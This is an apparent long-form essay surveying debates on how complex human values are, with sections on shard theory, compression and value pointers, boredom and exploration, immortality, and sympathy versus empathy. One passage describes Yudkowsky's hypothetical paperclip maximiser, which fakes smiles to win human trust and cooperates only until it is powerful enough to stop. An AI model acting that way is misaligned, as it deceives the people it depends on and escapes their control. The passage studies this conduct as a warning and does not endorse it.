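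Turner (2022) set out part of the case for shard theory in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can attach a reaction to a signal that always arrives at the same place. For instance, they could connect nerve cells in the eye to a circuit that detects cute faces and releases a reward. But genes cannot specify in advance where in the brain a learned concept such as death will be. Turner concluded that they cannot build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, their family or cheating on a partner, or whether they are thinking about reality or a simulation. If he is right, the preference for reality in the experience machine studies is not directly innate.

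Turner doubted that everyone's concept of a person forms in roughly the same part of the brain, where a circuit could locate it. He argued that people born blind develop a very different layout, so such a circuit would target the wrong area in their brains, yet they care about others too. He first put the chance that evolution had somehow overcome this problem at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

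Some commenters thought these odds much too low. One argued that evolution has solved the problem many times by using a simple innate detector as a temporary stand-in. The detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing at one stage of development, and then the learned concept takes over. A newly hatched gosling that follows the first large moving thing it sees usually becomes attached to its mother, though sometimes to a person. Another commenter pointed out that organisms were regulating their own bodies long before they had complex brains, so genes could attach goals to internal states such as hunger and leave the brain to learn what in the world changes those states. Turner largely accepted this second point but did not see how it helped explain love for one's family.

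Both objections concern how specific the innate starting signals are, and both still leave much of the detail to learning. Byrnes thinks the signals are more specific than "crude" suggests. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, includes the cortex, and begins life producing useless outputs. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains hardwired reactions and sends the rewards that direct learning, so that a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to seek status. Byrnes places the drives behind love, guilt and a sense of justice in the Steering Subsystem. He therefore faces Turner's problem of how hardwired circuits connect to learned concepts, which he addresses in *Neuroscience of human social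 instincts* (2026).

Recent maps of the mouse brain offer some support for the idea that the innate part of human values is complicated. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of nerve cells, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more cells. They propose that these deep regions act as a reward function with many parts. In rodents, researchers have found specific groups of cells that can produce thirst, itching, nausea or even the experience of social isolation. However, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and much of this variety presumably serves tasks such as breathing and swallowing. The number of cell types is also only a rough guide to how many bits of information the innate part contains.

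Miller objected to shard theory on the grounds that values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He argued that heritability should fall if experience gradually took over from a few innate rewards. Byrnes replied that people may need time to find the ways of life that suit their innate rewards. For example, a child disposed towards authoritarian politics may not hear any authoritarian arguments until adulthood.

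Heritability is a limited guide to how much information values contain. It measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic variation. Genes cause people to have two legs, but the number of legs has low heritability because most exceptions are due to accidents. Conversely, a few inherited settings, such as the strength of a person's curiosity, could make values highly heritable while taking very few bits to record.

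### What counts as a value

Byrnes likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and says he could name 5,000 more things he likes. Each of these obviously doesn't have its own gene. He estimates that a full description of what one adult likes and wants would take millions or even billions of lines. At 50 characters a line, a billion lines is 50 gigabytes, more than sixty times the size of the human genome.

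Some of this may not belong in a description of human values. Byrnes complains that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires. The description is enormous if it includes things like a fondness for one river, but it may be thousands of times shorter if it includes only the underlying sense of beauty. Much of the disagreement about how complex values are could come from people counting different things.

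Sotala offers a definition that falls between the innate drives and the particular likes. He starts from a distinction in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. A reward is what the agent gets now, while the value of a state s is the total reward it can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent learns faster if it groups together situations with similar prospects. An AI system that learned to play 49 Atari games did something like this in *Space Invaders*, where it formed similar representations of some screens that looked different because they were about equally promising. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts of this kind, which group together situations in which a person has been rewarded before and which the person comes to value for their own sake.

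Under this definition, friendship is a value, and liking Dani is an instance of it. The definition also explains how something can start as a means to reward and become a terminal value. Sotala calls the definition preliminary. It does not settle how long the description would be, because a concept like friendship covers a vast range of situations.

People also have to apply their values to situations nobody has faced before. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. A list of people's past preferences would not have shown whether to extend the old rule to aeroplanes. Deciding that would have required knowing why people cared about owning land. A description meant to guide the distant future would need to include many such reasons.

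*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* considers the opposite possibility, that human values vary along only a few dimensions. People's preferences would then be inconsistent because the brain loses detail when it compresses a complicated world into a handful of quantities. Values would also be much easier to infer from behaviour. But values with few dimensions could still need a long description. If fairness were one of ten dimensions, its weight would take only a few bits to record, but defining fairness might take a great many.

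### Testing the counting argument

Yudkowsky's general argument for incompressibility rests on a simple proof. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ strings can be shortened by more than k bits. Arbital's figure of 1 in 1,024 is 1 in 2¹⁰, so it matches a saving of ten bits, not ten bytes.

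The weak step is again treating human values as a random string. The same reasoning would suggest that nobody can compress a novel, yet ordinary software shrinks English text to less than half its size.

A better version of the argument counts the possible outcomes of the process that produced human values. Suppose evolution and culture could have produced any of 2ᵇ different sets of values, all equally likely. Even someone who understood the process perfectly would usually need about b bits to specify which set it had produced. By the same proof as before, fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ of the outcomes could be described in fewer than b − k bits.

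The answer then depends on how differently human values could have turned out. If nearly every intelligent social species would develop curiosity and loyalty, those values add almost nothing to b. But if humans came to love music, or to laugh, largely by chance, each such accident adds to b. A principle as short as "maximise pleasure" could be exactly right only if almost none of these accidents affected what people value. That seems unlikely, but this is a claim about history and psychology that a theorem about strings can't establish.

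Arbital's imaginary program that reruns evolution shows how small b might be in principle. If the program creates a hundred billion intelligent species, picking out one of them takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Nobody could run such a program, but the example shows that the counting argument does not rule out a short description of human values. At most, the argument suggests that using a short description would take an enormous amount of work.

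### A short pointer to complex values

Someone who knows "Happy Birthday" can sing it after hearing only the title, while someone who doesn't know it needs the notes. The tune is equally complex in both cases, but the first person already has the information and only needs to be told which tune to sing.

Conditional complexity makes this exact. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) defines K(y | x) as the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x as input. Let m be a detailed model of human beings and v a full description of what they value. Apart from a small correction, the two are related by

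K(m, v) = K(m) + K(v | m)

A model that predicts what people will buy, fight for and grieve over must contain a great deal of information about their values. If it has a million concepts and one of them is "what humans value", 20 bits are enough to pick that one out, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. K(v | m) can therefore be tiny even if K(v) is billions of bits.

This is compatible with the complexity thesis. Arbital defines complexity for a machine that has to be complete "without further looking at humans", and a system with a good model of people has already looked at them closely. But the practical conclusion changes, because programmers who could never write out the long description might not have to if the system acquires it in some other way. Whether today's language models have done so is a separate, empirical question.

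Even with a perfect model, a pointer has to pick out the right concept from among similar ones. What people say they value can differ from what they crave, what they enjoy once they have it, and what they would endorse after reflection. Choosing among these four concepts takes only two bits, but the wrong choice could lead to a very different future. Sotala describes a game in which young children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and get whichever tray they do not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A system that inferred their values from their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

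Engineers also have to be able to find what the pointer refers to. Turner's argument about the genome began with this problem. A trained AI may well have a concept of trees, but nobody can say before training where in the network it will be, so nobody can write a goal that refers to it. A low K(v | m) means only that a short pointer exists. No general procedure can find the shortest one, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, although engineers would need only a pointer that worked.

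Turner thought the comparison with the genome might help. If evolution attached rewards to learned concepts, engineers may be able to copy the method, though he allowed that it might depend on something they could not reproduce. If it did not, people come to care about their families without any innate circuit that recognises the thought of a family, so simple rewards and the right experiences are enough to produce at least some complex values, without anyone having to locate the concept first.

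## Boredom and the value of novelty

Yudkowsky thought boredom was a much more complex value than the simple wish to avoid repetition that it seems to be. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities, and he thought that losing any one of the three would remove most of the future's expected value. By "boredom" he mainly meant the desire for a steady supply of new things that lies behind the unpleasant feeling.

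### Which repetitions are boring

Almost anyone would hate to play one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, but people breathe thousands of times a day without wanting to stop, and nobody minds that the laws of physics stay the same. Yudkowsky's starting point was that an activity is boring when it no longer teaches a person anything. This explains why the video game gets boring, but it doesn't explain why breathing doesn't, since breathing teaches people nothing either.

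He therefore exempted two groups of activities. Some, such as breathing and cell division, offer so few possibilities that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Others, such as thinking, are so general that people can do them all the time and still have an immense variety of things to do. Yudkowsky imagined a physicist who gets bored with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, decides to believe whatever people post on the message board 4chan, and makes no more discoveries. So people should look for novelty at a middle level, in things like games, problems and works of art.

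To illustrate the upper limit, Yudkowsky described a conscious version of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It enjoys chess because every opponent and position is different. Then it becomes able to watch its own program run, and at this level all its games look the same, because the program always scores the positions, sorts the moves, extends the best one and starts again. Yudkowsky admitted a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would have this effect on him. He thought it unlikely, because knowing roughly how the brain learns does not let anyone watch it happen, and a mind that could edit itself could choose not to be bored by its own workings.

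Some commenters proposed a simpler rule, that people do not get bored with something that is only a means to an end. Players of *Super Mario Brothers* do not tire of jumping, because jumping gets them to the next platform. The rule covers both breathing and reasoning without any mention of levels. But it exempts too much, since many people find assembly-line work very dull even though it is a means to a wage.

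Yudkowsky was describing how boredom ought to work in the long run. He expected the brain's actual mechanism to respond to cruder signals, such as how predictable an activity is and how much effort it seems to take.

### What counts as the same thing

A *Super Mario Brothers* level with a different colour of sky is still the same level. An ordinary screen can show about 16.8 million colours, so someone could play a five-minute level for about 160 years without seeing the same sky twice, but few people would say that person had been playing new games all that time.

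Yudkowsky imagined aliens who feel boredom differently from humans, or not at all. Some would count a game as new if only its colours had changed. They would never be bored, but humans would see a whole civilisation doing one thing over and over. Others would not mind repetition at all, and might spend their lives playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game anyone had discovered, while unconscious machines searched for a better one.

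Aliens who counted far more things as "the same thing" might observe one day of one human life and see no reason to look at anyone else. Humans would find the aliens' civilisation needlessly chaotic, because nobody in it would play a game for long enough to get good at it. But if two species had roughly the same sense of what counts as repetition, each might enjoy visiting the other. They would recognise each other's art as skilful and still find it new.

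The instruction "avoid repetition" can therefore be this short only if the person following it already knows which differences matter. For example, a game of chess counts as new if the opponent changes, but not if only the set of pieces does. A full description of how humans value novelty would have to settle many cases like this.

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make machines curious. One common method rewards an agent for reaching situations it fails to predict, which encourages it to leave familiar places. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such agents in a virtual maze with a television they could switch to a new random picture. The agents could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing channels stayed rewarding, and they took much longer to learn to reach the goal of the maze. They sought unpredictability, which is not what people mean by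 novelty. Schmidhuber's formula for curiosity rewards learning instead of surprise, so it avoids this particular problem.

### How far exploring pays

Any agent that learns from experience has to choose between using the best option it knows, called exploitation, and looking for a better one, called exploration. Yudkowsky thought an ideal agent would explore only for as long as it expected the search to be worthwhile, so he did not think every intelligent agent would get bored with exploiting from time to time.

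Suppose a player has a fixed number of tries on an endless row of slot machines. Each machine pays the same prize every time, and the prizes are spread evenly between $0 and $1. One try is enough to learn everything about a machine. When m tries remain and the best prize so far is x, the player can take x again or try a new machine, which pays 1/2 on average. Trying a new one therefore costs x − 1/2 on this turn. In return, there is a chance of 1 − x that it will beat the old prize, by (1 − x)/2 on average, and the player could then collect the difference on each of the m − 1 later tries. Trying a new machine is worthwhile if

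(m − 1)(1 − x)²/2 > x − 1/2

which simplifies to

x < √m / (√m + 1)

Once the best prize reaches this limit, the player should keep pulling the same machine until the end. A player who follows this rule will, on average, try a number of machines close to the square root of the total number of tries:

| Total tries | Prize worth settling for at the start | Machines tried, on average | Share of tries spent exploring |
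|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.91 | about 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | $0.99 | about 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

In a longer game the player tries more machines, but spends a smaller share of the time trying new ones. A player with a million tries will typically use about 999,000 of them on machines they already know, nearly all on the same one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *exploration vs exploitation* describes a similar pattern in machine learning. A program picks a random action with some probability, which falls as it learns, and otherwise takes the best action it knows.

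Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximiser to behave in much the same way. It would first put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. It would do less research as the returns fell, then spend the rest of time repeating the best method it had found. He thought a machine with every human value except boredom would treat experiences the same way and replay the best one for ever.

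### Whether every agent would get bored

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps organisms decide when to explore. If so, any agent might benefit from something like it. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argued that boredom is a universal instrumental value, because agents search badly if they stay too long in one place. On this view, nobody needs to program boredom into a machine, and the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because it has nothing left to find.

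The slot machine example supports this objection if the world keeps changing. Suppose the casino changes every prize after every 100 tries. The player then has to search again each time, and will use about 10% of their tries to explore, however long the game lasts.

Another critic of Yudkowsky noted that spiders and sea urchins live very monotonous lives without apparent harm, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from monotony. The animals that suffer tend to have long lives and large brains, and to live in varied or changing surroundings where they must keep learning. The critic concluded that as long as intelligent agents compete, they will keep changing the world for one another, and only those that keep learning will stay powerful.

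These are good reasons to expect powerful agents to keep exploring, but only when it helps them achieve their goals. One defender of the view that boredom is universal granted that a gold-mining machine would never get bored with digging holes, though it would get bored with unprofitable research. A player who has found a machine that pays the full dollar has no reason to try another, but many people would still want to see what the other machines do.

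Exploring might stay useful forever. One participant in a discussion of *Value is Fragile* argued that the universe may have no single best strategy, since there are infinitely many hard mathematical problems and some of them might matter even for making paperclips. Another replied that perfect strategies tend to be dull. The video game *Elden Ring* is meant to challenge skilled players for many hours, but by 2022 players had found a way to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. Even if a machine's work stayed varied forever, unconscious programs could do all of it, and then nobody would experience anything new.

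A drive can also begin as a means and become an end. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that looking for information is so important to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, independent of immediate reward. Yudkowsky thought novelty had become an end in this way, like the other things evolution made people want.

### How much novelty people want

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. He thought that when they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it.

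Others replied in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom* that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. The people Hanson had in mind do not eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema, and they would probably find a life as repetitive as one level of a video game unbearable. They may also learn without thinking of it as learning, like football players practising their kicks. Someone who plays *Mario Kart* thousands of times often plays with friends, and other people are a rich source of novelty. One commenter could watch *King Kong* again and again, partly because he noticed something new each time.

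Another commenter objected that if novelty includes watching the same film again, the word no longer has its ordinary meaning. This objection is serious because if Yudkowsky's defenders count every repeated pleasure as novel so long as people still enjoy it, nothing could count as evidence against them. Their examples suggest that nearly everyone wants some variety, but not that everyone wants to keep learning.

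We can test Hanson's explanation in terms of status by asking whether people would still want novelty if they could get the same status more easily without it. If someone who buys a new car every year would be just as happy to drive one car for ever and keep the status, the novelty was only a means. This is probably true of some people and not others.

People also differ in how much novelty they need. One commenter proposed dividing the future's energy equally between people who enjoy bowling or *Mario Kart* and people who need ever more complex games. The second group would use up its share quickly, while the first could go on enjoying itself for much longer.

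In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with nothing but their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. Among those who had said, after a sample shock, that they would pay to avoid another, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once. They already knew what the shock felt like, so they can't have learned much from it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike having nothing to do than that they want new insights.

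Boredom also has drawbacks. According to *The Good of Boredom*, researchers have found that people who get bored easily tend to be angrier and more anxious, depressed and apathetic. These are correlations, so boredom may not be the cause. But if boredom does contribute to these problems, people who could edit their own minds might want to remove it.

The LessWrong post *against against boredom* opposes removing boredom because doing so would improve people's feelings but not their well-being. It argues that filling the world with interesting things is a better way to prevent boredom. In Post45's *Bored As Hell*, the philosopher Martin Hägglund goes further, arguing that people who could never be bored with their own activities would have no reason to change how they live and could not be committed to doing anything. This seems too strong, because regret or ambition can also lead people to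 change their lives. But someone who removed boredom and kept nothing else that favoured variety might end up repeating a single activity, like the aliens with their one video game.

### Whether an endless life would become boring

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people who lived for ever would inevitably become bored. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and is more than 300 years old. She no longer finds joy in anything, refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

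Williams's argument depends on a distinction between conditional and categorical desires, which *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) explains. Someone in pain may want medicine for as long as they are alive without wanting to stay alive, so their desire for it is conditional. Categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a novel, give people a reason to go on living. Williams thought that a person of a given character could have only a limited range of categorical desires, and that after enough time everything that could make sense to that person would already have happened. In his view, someone who escaped this by acquiring completely new desires would no longer be the same person.

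Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think Williams may be right about some people but not everyone. They think 300 years is far too short to exhaust a person's interests. They also point to projects that are not about oneself, such as curing diseases, which can go on because new diseases keep appearing. Even if physicists found a complete theory of the universe, people would still have to work on applying it.

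Some pleasures may never wear out. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer argued in 1994 that there is no good reason to think people would tire of every pleasure if they spaced them out properly. The philosopher Corliss Lamont said he still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. Liking water may be a weak reason to live for ever, but Fischer claimed only that enough repeatable pleasures could provide some reason to go on. He agreed that a life of good meals, beautiful music and great sex once a month would leave out much of what people care about, such as friendship and helping others.

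The philosophers Todd May and Martha Nussbaum have a different worry. If people had unlimited time, they could put everything off, and their choices and relationships might matter less to them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this applies only to people whom nothing could kill. Someone immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident, and one researcher calculated that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average. That is long enough for several careers, but the person could never be sure of having time for another.

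Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, argue that Williams overlooked the difference between situational boredom, a reaction to a particular activity, and habitual boredom, a general lack of interest. A singer who has sung the same songs for 300 years may well be bored with them, but it does not follow that she would lose interest in everything, which is what Williams needed to show.

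In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, August Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, in which some people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Gorman accepts that people might escape boredom by finding endlessly interesting projects, or by forgetting old projects and taking them up again. Whether this would work for someone depends on traits that they probably cannot assess in advance. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) is more sceptical still, and concludes that neither Williams nor one of his recent critics has firm grounds for their claims, because nobody has lived nearly long enough to provide evidence.

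Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that pessimists imagine life's projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish. They object that people keep writing new books. But the number of possible books of a given length is finite. A text of 500,000 characters chosen from 30 symbols can take about 10⁷³⁸⁵⁶⁰ forms. An immortal would eventually get through them all, though someone who lived for 5,775 years would not come close.

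Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and many of the rest differ by only a few words. The number of meaningfully different books in the library depends on how much two books must differ for the second to be worth reading. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines an immortal who has seen billions of great works of art and no longer finds new ones different in a way that matters. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people want more from art than new information. They think it would be bizarre for someone to say that they have had many friends and got what there is to get out of them.

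In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from the question of whether a life is really interesting. Future technology might switch off the feeling, so the harder problem is whether interesting things would run out. They might if only profound discoveries count, but by that standard most people's lives are most interesting in infancy, when they learn that there is a world outside them and that objects still exist when nobody is looking. Adults rarely discover anything as important again, yet most still find plenty to interest them.

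## Sympathy and romance as values that involve other minds

A person alone with an endless supply of new games could satisfy the desire for novelty, but sympathy and romantic love need somebody else. Yudkowsky thought sympathy mattered even more than boredom, and in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) he put it first among the qualities aliens would need for humans to relate to them.

### Predicting feelings and sharing them

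Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean a way of predicting other people. Brains are so complicated that nobody could predict a person's behavior by studying their brain from the outside, as one might study a car. But people have similar brains, so they can predict someone else by putting their own brain into a similar state. To guess how a colleague will take bad news, for example, people imagine receiving it and notice how they feel.

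He uses "sympathy" to mean being moved by what someone else feels. A sympathetic person smiles when a friend smiles and winces when the friend is hurt. A person can have empathy without sympathy. A torturer might be very good at working out which threat would frighten a prisoner most, and feel nothing when the prisoner was afraid.

Psychologists often use these words differently. In *Against Empathy*, Paul Bloom (2014) uses "empathy" for feeling what others feel, which Adam Smith called sympathy, and "cognitive empathy" for working out what they think and want. He distinguishes both from compassion, a more distant kind of love and concern (*The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" for both feeling another person's pain and wanting to relieve it, so he does not discuss people who want to relieve the pain without feeling it.

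### Why evolution might have produced sympathy

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c

where c is what the help costs the helper, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and gains are in surviving offspring. For full siblings r is 1/2, so selection favours help that costs 1 and gives a brother 3, since 1.5 is more than 1. It does not favour the same help to a cousin, for whom r is only 1/8.

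Hamilton's rule doesn't specify what the helper feels. A mother could have separate urges to feed her child, keep it warm, and so on. But if she is happy when the child is happy and hurt when it is hurt, this single tendency will lead her to help in all these ways. She could instead have a direct desire for the child to get what it wants, but Yudkowsky thought this was less likely to evolve, because genes would have to define "wanting". If the brain already copied other people's states to predict them, making the copied states pleasant or painful was a much smaller change.

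He thought sympathy then spread from relatives to allies. Vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their colony, and one specific urge is enough for that. People exchange many kinds of favours, and in Yudkowsky's view the most formidable person is usually the one who can call on the most friends. Someone who shares their friends' pleasures will do them a lot of favours, and someone who winces when they wince will avoid making them angry. A favour to an unrelated friend pays if

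w × b > c

where w is the chance that the friend will return it and b is now what the returned favour is worth.

These formulas only show when helping is advantageous. A sense of duty or a fear of gossip could produce the same help, so Yudkowsky's account of where sympathy came from is a plausible guess. He was unsure how widely people feel sympathy. They can clearly stop feeling it for enemies. He suspected they feel it for strangers by default, but admitted he knew little anthropology.

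A computer can use a separate model to represent a person's feelings without having those feelings itself. Yudkowsky imagined a paperclip maximiser that still depends on humans. It would work out what makes them cooperate, and might display a smile when it made paperclips if this led people to trust it. He compared its attitude to that of someone operating a machine on which some levers release coins and others fire a bullet. The operator has to learn the right order in which to pull the levers, but does not care about the machine.

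The formula for favours also applies to this agent, with costs and benefits counted in paperclips. It will do people favours as long as w × b is greater than c. It will stop once it is powerful enough to manage without people's help, because nothing they could do in return will then be worth the cost. People, by contrast, often keep caring for a dying friend who can never repay them.

Before then, the agent might be a reliable trading partner and keep its treaties for fear of reprisals. Yudkowsky claimed that such an agent could never be a friend, and that a whole civilisation of them would not be friends with one another or notice that anything was missing. He was describing agents that choose whatever leads to the most expected utility, and did not argue that no machine could have sympathy.

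### What became of mirror neurons

Yudkowsky's account relied on mirror neurons, nerve cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers first found them in macaques, and the evidence that humans have them has strengthened since he wrote. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in 2010 Mukamel and colleagues recorded such cells directly in neurosurgical patients who were making or watching grasping movements and facial expressions.

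Mirror neurons now seem to do less than many scientists once hoped. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the brain areas containing these cells help people distinguish types of grip, but not infer why someone is picking up a cup. The same areas do help people copy other people's body movements. Researchers also failed to confirm a theory that faulty mirror neurons cause autism.

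Some scientists still think mirror neurons help people understand intentions. Critics point out that someone can make the same movement for many different purposes, so copying the movement does not reveal the purpose. Defenders reply that a person's purpose often affects how they move. For example, someone may reach for a cup slightly differently when they mean to drink from it than when they mean to clear the table.

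Researchers also dispute where mirror neurons come from. Heyes thinks they form after birth, according to BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*. When a parent repeatedly imitates a baby, the baby sees an action while performing it, and its brain learns to connect the two. Researchers still disagree about whether genes guide this learning.

These findings do not undermine the distinction between empathy and sympathy, which does not depend on any particular kind of cell. But they remove much of the support for Yudkowsky's explanation of how one turned into the other. If babies have to learn to mirror others, evolution may not have had a ready-made mirroring system to build on, and telling two grips apart is very different from feeling someone's grief. Yudkowsky also suggested that some aliens might have sympathy because mirror neurons could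 evolve more than once. If Heyes is right, aliens might easily acquire mirror neurons by living together and learning from one another, and still not care about each other at all.

### Psychopathy as a test case

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness and manipulation, so studying people who have it might show whether someone can understand feelings without being moved by them. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people. The participants watched films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again with instructions to empathise with the people in them. Afterwards, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which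 parts of their brains responded.

The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) reports that, during the first viewing, the brain areas that process movement, emotion and touch were less active in the offenders than in the other participants. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that people with psychopathy can share feelings but do not do so automatically. If so, therapists might do better to encourage patients to use this ability than to try to create it.

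With groups of 18 and 26, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate remaining difference. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a 2021 review, calls the researchers' interpretation "somewhat speculative" because it rests entirely on brain activity. The offenders may also have thought harder about what the people in the films felt without feeling any of it themselves.

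Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tried to deal with this last problem by asking people to rate their own emotions. They showed mostly unpleasant pictures to 67 people with criminal records, 15 of whom had high psychopathy scores. These 15 had weaker brain responses than the others when they only watched. When Shane and Groat asked them to increase their emotional response, activity rose in the relevant areas, and their ratings matched the scans. But the emotions were not specifically sympathy, since a picture can disgust or frighten someone who doesn't care about the person in it.

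Other results conflict with these. Decety and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, asked offenders to imagine other people in pain. The more callous and manipulative offenders still had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. By contrast, *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that the insula was more active in psychopathic offenders than in healthy people when they watched violent scenes. A strong response in these regions therefore does not prove that someone feels for the victim.

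The scans are consistent with the idea that psychopathy leaves the ability in place and removes the habit, but they do not establish it. The behaviour that defines the disorder is better evidence for a more basic distinction between recognising feelings and being moved by them. Manipulating people well requires some ability to predict them, and those who do it callously are evidently not moved by what they predict. A description of sympathy therefore has to include when people respond to feelings, whose feelings they respond to, and how strongly, as well as the ability to recognise them.

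### Whether sympathy is worth keeping

Bloom argues that people would make better moral decisions without what he calls empathy, which is close to Yudkowsky's sympathy. In *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), he compares it to a spotlight that directs help to where people need it but is narrow. In Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy*, he complains that empathy makes people care more about one little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. It also makes them care more about people from their own country or group, and the story of one person's suffering can lead a nation into a war that kills millions.

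Donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to "Baby Jessica", a girl who had fallen into a well, after television covered her rescue, while ignoring countless others who were suffering at the same time. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki accepts this example of empathy's failings and adds others, such as that people of low status who empathise with those above them become less willing to criticise unfair rules.

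Zaki replies that these failures often reflect what people want to feel rather than what they are able to feel. Lonely people pay closer attention to others' feelings, and people who think their friends value empathy show more of it, even towards outsiders. He and two colleagues also found that people make more effort to empathise if they believe empathy is a skill they can improve. Persson and Savulescu (2017) similarly argue in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that reason can partly correct the bias, because empathy involves imagining what others feel and people can choose whom to imagine. They concede that empathy cannot cope with large numbers, since nobody can imagine the pain of a million people one by one.

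Zaki also thinks sympathy makes moral action more effective. People under stress find it hard to follow abstract principles, but emotions still move them to act. People also feel closer to helpers who share their feelings. Older people who volunteer have a lower risk of death, but only if they volunteer for the sake of others. This finding is a correlation, and it may arise because healthier people are better able to think about others. Zaki agrees with Bloom that principles are a better guide for public policy.

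But this dispute is about whether sympathy helps people make good moral decisions, while Yudkowsky was interested in whether people want it for its own sake. Someone could agree with Bloom about how to spend an aid budget and still want friends who share their sadness. The test used for freedom and happiness works here too. Suppose that fair and compassionate officials who never shared anyone's feelings made every decision better than people do now. If sympathy were only a means to good decisions, nobody would mind if it then disappeared from private life as well.

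In *Empathy, Anger and Richness of Life* (2017), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers what they would hope for on a planet so distant that humans could never have contact with it. He would hope for a society full of love and hate, art and sport, great achievements and great failures. A planet of calm sages with rational compassion but no empathy or anger would seem to him a lesser world. He says he does not know how to argue for this and can only invite readers to consider whether they agree.

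Some of Schwitzgebel's readers disagreed. One pointed out that humans may lack many possible emotions, and asked whether he would keep wishing for more without limit. If not, a world with fewer emotions might sometimes be better. Another thought anger would be better with a much weaker urge to harm people, and a third asked why a world without anger should be less complex instead of complex in a different way. Schwitzgebel replied that something else might make up for the loss, but it would still be a loss. The world would be poorer without Picasso's paintings even if another artist had produced different ones.

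This is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Schwitzgebel's sages still want one another to do well, and a world with their compassion, and perhaps music and science too, would still have a lot of value. The paperclip maximiser has neither sympathy nor compassion. So if losing concern for others would ruin the future, it may do so only when both are lost, and a future that kept compassion alone might lose only part of what people value.

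### The argument against tailored partners

Yudkowsky discussed romance in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009). Someone in an online chat had remarked that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky took this as a minimum standard: any serious proposal for a utopia should be at least as much fun. But he objected to the catgirls, by which he meant nonsentient romantic partners that a manufacturer could design to suit each customer perfectly.

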